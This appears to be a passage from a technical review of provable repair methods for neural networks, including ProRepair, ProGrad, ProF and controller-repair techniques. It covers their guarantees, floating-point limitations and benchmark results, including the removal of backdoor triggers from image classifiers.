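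In some linear programs, small rounding errors have large effects on the solution. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* warns that the violations can then exceed the tolerance, and it recommends checking them after the run. JuMP is a modelling language that works with many solvers, and its *Tolerances and numerical issues* also warns that a solver can at worst return a "wrong" solution or miss one that exists.

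This matters because a minimal repair usually leaves the network only just satisfying the property, so a tiny error in a weight can break it. In a deep network, later weights can also magnify a small violation of an early layer's bounds.

One simple remedy is to ask for slightly more than the property requires, such as an output between −0.799 and −0.401. Another is to have a verifier with careful rounding check the network independently, which is possible because the weights no longer change once the solver has returned them. MN-BaB and DeepT did this check in the image and sentence tests.

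Even a careful verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network that computes with real numbers. Computers round, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, so the order can vary from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can bound the idealised output correctly and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

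The alternative is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its best configuration, CBMC, one of the more successful, gave 375 correct answers, 69 wrong ones, and no verdict on the rest.

For ordinary networks, a safety margin well above the rounding error is probably enough in practice. But the margin is an engineering judgement unless someone has computed a bound on the rounding error for the hardware in use.

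### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof is also only as useful as the property it proves. Tao and Thakur name this as PREPARED's main limitation, because the engineer has to express safety or reliability as a formula, which may not be possible for a chatbot, for example. They hope that researchers will find simpler substitutes for complex properties or learn specifications from data. The difficulty already appears with the foggy photographs, where the classifier's owner wants the correct label in any fog, but the program can express only the correct label within half a brightness step of 50 particular images.

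### Later work

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) addresses requirements on a network's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. Such a requirement could limit how sharply a controller reacts. The paper's method, ProGrad, fixes each input's activation pattern, as APRNN does. The gradient is then a product of weight matrices, and because only one layer's weights can change, it is linear in those weights. In the running example, the gradient at x = 0.75 is minus the first weight, w, so the requirement that the output not fall faster than 0.8 per unit there becomes w ≤ 0.8.

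The ProGrad experiments included tests on explanations, which are gradient-based scores that indicate which parts of an input influenced the answer. For 1,000 noisy photographs, ProGrad edited the image network ResNet152 so that its explanations closely matched those for the clean versions. It met every constraint in just under four hours, and accuracy fell from 78.31% to 77.43%. On two small language models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, it met all the constraints for up to 200 sentences in 9 to 32 minutes. Accuracy changed by less than one point on Llama and rose by more than two on Qwen3. The best fine-tuning baseline met 67% of the constraints.

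ProGrad guarantees nothing about inputs between the listed ones. Tao and Thakur suggest using the techniques of APRNN and PREPARED to extend it to regions, but leave this to future work.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also bases repair on interval bounds. Its method, ProF, uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, which gives provable guarantees against individual discrimination.

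Outside researchers will find it hard to check PREPARED's results because Tao and Thakur did not release the code with the paper, citing intellectual property restrictions. The University of California's *Technique for Safe and Trusted AI* lists a pending patent on provable editing and names both as inventors.

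## ProRepair: gradient steps, verification and splitting of the input region

PRDNN, APRNN and PREPARED each use a linear program to solve for the weights of one layer at a time. ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, instead trains several layers at once by gradient descent and relies on a verifier for the proof. It leaves the last part of the network unchanged, including the output layer and one or two layers of activation functions, and trains everything before that part. Ma and colleagues chose this division because the last layers determine which internal values lead to which answer, and they found that repairing those layers often changes the answers for many other inputs.

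### Point repair through a box of features

An input's features are the values that pass from the trained part of the network to the fixed part. For each faulty input, ProRepair looks for a small box of features, close to the current ones, that the fixed layers provably map to correct outputs:

1. It centres a box of radius r on the current features.
2. A verification tool, auto-LiRPA, computes a linear lower bound on the margin by which each output requirement holds in the box. If no margin can be negative, the search ends.
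3. Otherwise, ProRepair adds up the bounds for the unproved requirements, moves the centre to the point in the box where the sum is highest, and returns to step 2.

In the running example, let the fixed part be the output layer. The input x = 1.5 has features (1.5, 0.5) and the output −1. With r = 0.05, the search takes three moves:

| Moves | Centre of the box | Outputs from the box |
|---|---|---|
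| 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | −1.1 to −0.9 |
| 1 | (1.45, 0.55) | −1 to −0.8 |
| 2 | (1.4, 0.6) | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| 3 | (1.35, 0.65) | −0.8 to −0.6 |

ProRepair then trains the earlier layers to reduce the distance between each input's features and the final centre, averaged over all listed inputs. Ma and colleagues prove that the output for an input is correct once that input's distance is at most r. No feature can then differ from the centre by more than r, so the features lie in the box, and the fixed layers map everything in the box to a correct output. They measure the distance to the centre because the distance to the box reaches zero at its surface, so training could stall before the features are properly inside.

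Training stops as soon as every listed output is correct, which can happen earlier than the theorem requires. ProRepair uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that at first moves all parameters by about the same amount. In the example, the output reaches −0.8 when each hidden weight and bias has moved by 0.04. The features are then (1.4, 0.6), about 0.07 from the centre.

Either stage can fail even if a repair exists. In the example, the search always fails if the radius is above 0.1, because the outputs from any box then span more than 0.4, the full width of the allowed range. Training may run out of steps.

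For a finite list of inputs, the theorem gives a reason to expect training to work, but the proof that it worked comes from running the network on each input. The box seems to improve the result, because when Ma and colleagues replaced it with a single feature point found by gradient search, accuracy stayed high but the repairs generalised less well.

### Region repair by bounding and splitting

To repair a whole region P, ProRepair keeps a list of boxes that together cover it. At first the list contains only P. The method then repeats these steps:

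1. It computes linear lower bounds on the margins for the whole network over each box. If they prove the property on every box, it returns the network.
2. For each unproved box, it finds the input where the sum of the unproved bounds is lowest. It runs the network on this likely worst input and keeps it if it really violates the property.
3. It cuts each unproved box in half. (In the first round it skips this step.)
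4. It applies point repair to the inputs it kept.

On [0.5, 1.5], suppose auto-LiRPA bounds the second neuron from below by zero. The lower bound on the output is then −x, which is lowest at x = 1.5. The real output there is −1, so ProRepair repairs that input as above. The new network is

f(x) = −ReLU(0.96x − 0.04) + ReLU(1.04x − 0.96).

Its lower bound is now 0.08x − 0.92, which falls to −0.88 at x = 0.5. The property remains unproved, but the real output at 0.5 is −0.44, which is allowed, so this round finds nothing to repair. Cutting the interval at x = 1 solves this, because the bounds on both halves then lead to x = 1, where the output is −0.84, a real violation. After that repair, only inputs between about 0.895 and 1 still violate the property, and these are left for later rounds.

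With several input dimensions, ProRepair cuts along the one with the highest refinement score:

score of dimension i = width of the box in dimension i × sum of |wᵢ| over the unproved requirements,

where wᵢ is the coefficient of input i in the linear bound. If one input has width 2 and coefficient 0.1, and another has width 1 and coefficient 0.5, the scores are 0.2 and 0.5. ProRepair cuts the second, although it is narrower.

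ProRepair never lists a box's vertices, because it can minimise a linear function over the box one coordinate at a time. The sign of each coordinate's coefficient determines whether to use its lower or upper limit, so a 784-dimensional box needs only 784 choices. ProRepair also doesn't need activation patterns to be fixed within a box, because the bounding lines are valid whether a neuron is active or not. Similar lines exist for tanh and GELU, which the provable LP-based methods handle poorly or not at all.

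### What a returned network guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that region repair is sound, since it returns a network only when the bounds prove the property on every box. The loop always ends, because each failed round cuts at least one box in two and ProRepair stops when the list exceeds 10,000 boxes. It then returns no network, and this failure doesn't show whether a repair exists. The method doesn't minimise the change to the weights, although keeping the features close to their old values probably limits that change.

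Each round repairs only the latest violations, so it can break a box that passed before. The next verification detects this but cannot prevent it. *ShardNet* (2026), a paper on training neural controllers under hard constraints, calls this a "whac-a-mole" problem and notes that it affects many repair methods based on counterexamples.

Ma and colleagues give a running time that grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. They treat the maximum number of boxes as a constant, but the number a proof needs can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

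### Corrupted digits and hidden triggers

Ma and colleagues first tested point repair on corrupted MNIST digits, where REASSURE hardly generalised at all. The other methods gave these averages on the same six-layer network:

| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.29% | 75.26% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 1.6 s |
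| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 100 s |

Over all the networks in this test, ProRepair took 1.8 seconds on average, PRDNN 9 seconds and REASSURE more than 4,000. The claim that ProRepair is 5 to 2,000 times as fast as earlier provable methods comes from these figures. However, PRDNN can prove that no repair exists in its chosen layer, which a failed training run cannot do.

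The second task was to remove backdoors, which make a network give the attacker's chosen label to any image with a trigger, such as a white square in one corner. Ma and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network, data set and attack, each with 50 triggered images to correct. ProRepair corrected all 50 images in every combination, in at most 2.3 seconds. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.9 points on average, and the repaired networks correctly classified about 73% of other triggered images.

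PRDNN and APRNN gave much less consistent results. With a white-square trigger on CIFAR-10, they left a ResNet18 network about two percentage points more accurate than ProRepair did, but the network classified only 37% of the other triggered images correctly after PRDNN and 30% after APRNN, compared with 90% after ProRepair. On a set of traffic signs with the trigger blended into the whole image, PRDNN reduced a VGG11 network's accuracy from 97.6% to 8.4% and APRNN reduced it to 5.4%, while ProRepair left it at 96.7%. Part of the gap may arise because Ma and colleagues, to save memory, let the two LP-based methods edit only some rows of one layer's weight matrix. They also did not test plain fine-tuning on the 50 images until all were classified correctly, which would be the most informative comparison for a gradient-based method.

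Researchers also continue to develop repair methods that provide no proofs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate how much each neuron contributes to an error, then adjust the most suspicious ones with an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. They report accuracy losses typically below 2%. For backdoors, however, their method finds the suspicious neurons by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, which the owner of a compromised network may not have.

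### Boxes around images

Ma and colleagues also repaired networks over boxes in which some of an image's pixels could vary. With 16 free pixels on MNIST, ProRepair took less than a second, while APRNN took over 12,000 seconds on average. One APRNN repair lowered accuracy by 20 points, far more than in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10, ProRepair repaired all 50 boxes with 20 free dimensions and 41 of 50 with 160, while APRNN reached at most nine dimensions. Replacing auto-LiRPA's linear bounds with plain interval bounds reduced the number of boxes ProRepair repaired at 160 free dimensions from 41 to none.

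In the largest test, all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could vary, and ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 boxes. But each pixel could change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

### ACAS Xu and the missing baseline

The most striking result is for ACAS Xu, where ProRepair repaired all 36 networks tested and APRNN repaired only 8. The rule, φ2, covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. Ma and colleagues require "clear of conflict" to have the best score in this case. This is stricter than Katz and colleagues' definition, which only forbids it from having the worst score.

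ProRepair took 4.4 seconds per network on average and ended with between 22 and 445 boxes. The refinement score helped. When ProRepair always cut the widest dimension instead, it repaired 34 networks and averaged 358 refinement steps rather than 150. Linear bounds alone worked poorly on some of these large regions, so ProRepair also called a complete verifier when the list reached 100 boxes and each time it doubled after that.

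The comparison with APRNN depends on how the input region is divided. Ma and colleagues divided it by hand into more than 500 pieces for APRNN, whereas Tao and colleagues had used 27,600 pieces when they repaired N₂,₉ for five properties. A finer division might have prevented some of the 28 failures. The counterexample-guided loop of Boetius and colleagues had also repaired every network in its test, though for the weaker property φ2.

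Ma and colleagues don't cite PREPARED or include it among their baselines, although it appeared the year before ProRepair. They name PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE as the only provable methods they know of that work on medium-sized or larger networks, but PREPARED had already edited large image classifiers and repaired every ACAS Xu violation in its own test. The result of 36 against 8 therefore shows that ProRepair can repair far more than APRNN under these conditions, but not whether it is better than PREPARED.

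The study also reports no accuracy for the repaired ACAS Xu networks, because the training and test data are not public. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would count as a success, as a constant network would in PREPARED's test.

### Provable fairness repair

The same four researchers combined gradient training with a solver in ProF, the method of *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. Its goal is individual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same when only protected attributes, such as gender, race or age, change. For each person on a list, ProF considers all inputs that differ from that person's only in this way and repairs the network in two steps:

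1. Gradient descent shrinks the box of features that these inputs can produce, while an ordinary training loss on a small data set preserves accuracy.
2. A mixed-integer program makes the smallest change to the last layer that puts all the outputs for each person on the same side of the decision boundary. One yes-or-no variable per person selects the side.

A box of features would make the second step too strict, because it does not capture how the features vary together. ProF therefore bounds each feature by linear functions of the input. This leaves products of unknown weights and unknown features, which ProF removes with linear programming duality, as REASSURE does.

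In the running example, if only the output layer may change, a proof based on the box of features needs a change of ℓ1 size 1.8. Linear bounds reduce this to 1 or 0.4, depending on which line bounds the second neuron from below. The true minimum is 0.2.

The experiments used small networks that predict income, reoffending, credit risk and whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. The team repaired each network for 100 people from its training data. Averaged over nine combinations of data set and protected attribute:

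| | Original | Best earlier method (GRFT) | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions, 100 listed people | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Unfair decisions, full data set | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Unfair decisions, random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy lost, in points | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |

ProF took 18 seconds on average. Mixed-integer programs can take exponential time, but the number of yes-or-no variables depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network. The proof covers only the listed people and inputs similar to theirs. It shows that the network treats similar people consistently, not that its decisions are correct, so a network that refused everyone a loan would count as fair.

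### Controllers that act over time

Two papers from November 2026 apply similar combinations to controllers, where a harmless-looking action can make a collision unavoidable several steps later. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair both the controller and the proof of safety. The proof is a second network, called a barrier certificate, which assigns a number to each state of the system. The number is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step can make it positive if it was not already. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

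A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside, they try up to three stages:

1. A linear program chooses new last-layer weights for the certificate and minimises the total violation of its conditions.
2. If some violation remains, gradient descent changes the controller to reduce it, and the method solves the linear program again after each update.
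3. If this takes too long, they retrain both networks inside the box.

The linear program checks a grid of states, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. A final check confirms that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

In tests on four control tasks with five new obstacles each, the repair succeeded every time. Retraining from scratch succeeded within two hours only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks. In those cases, local repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast, a reported average of 17.3. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original controller. The first obstacle usually required changes to the controller, but the linear program alone handled most of the later ones. Repair may be harder with more state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with them.

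*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the verifier finds a possible path to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches backwards for a step where a different action would avoid that state. A constraint solver then chooses an action for each cell so that all the requirements found so far are met, and a patch changes only the cells that need it. The patch resembles those of REASSURE, but it doesn't need a strip in which to fade out, because the original controller already jumps between cells.

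Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound and always terminates. It is also complete relative to the verifier's approximations if it searches all actions and the constraint solver does not run out of time. In one test, it repaired all five cruise controllers, with a proof that covers unlimited time. When the researchers specified in advance which states make a collision unavoidable, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the action in about 8% of the cells, compared with 25 seconds and 97% for a loop of fine-tuning and verification.

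They also tried REASSURE on a comparable ReLU controller. Its patches changed even less, but the verifier did not support the patched architecture, so they could not prove the result safe. ReachECO's search takes a lot of computation when it has to correct an action many steps before the danger, and the tests covered only systems with few state variables.
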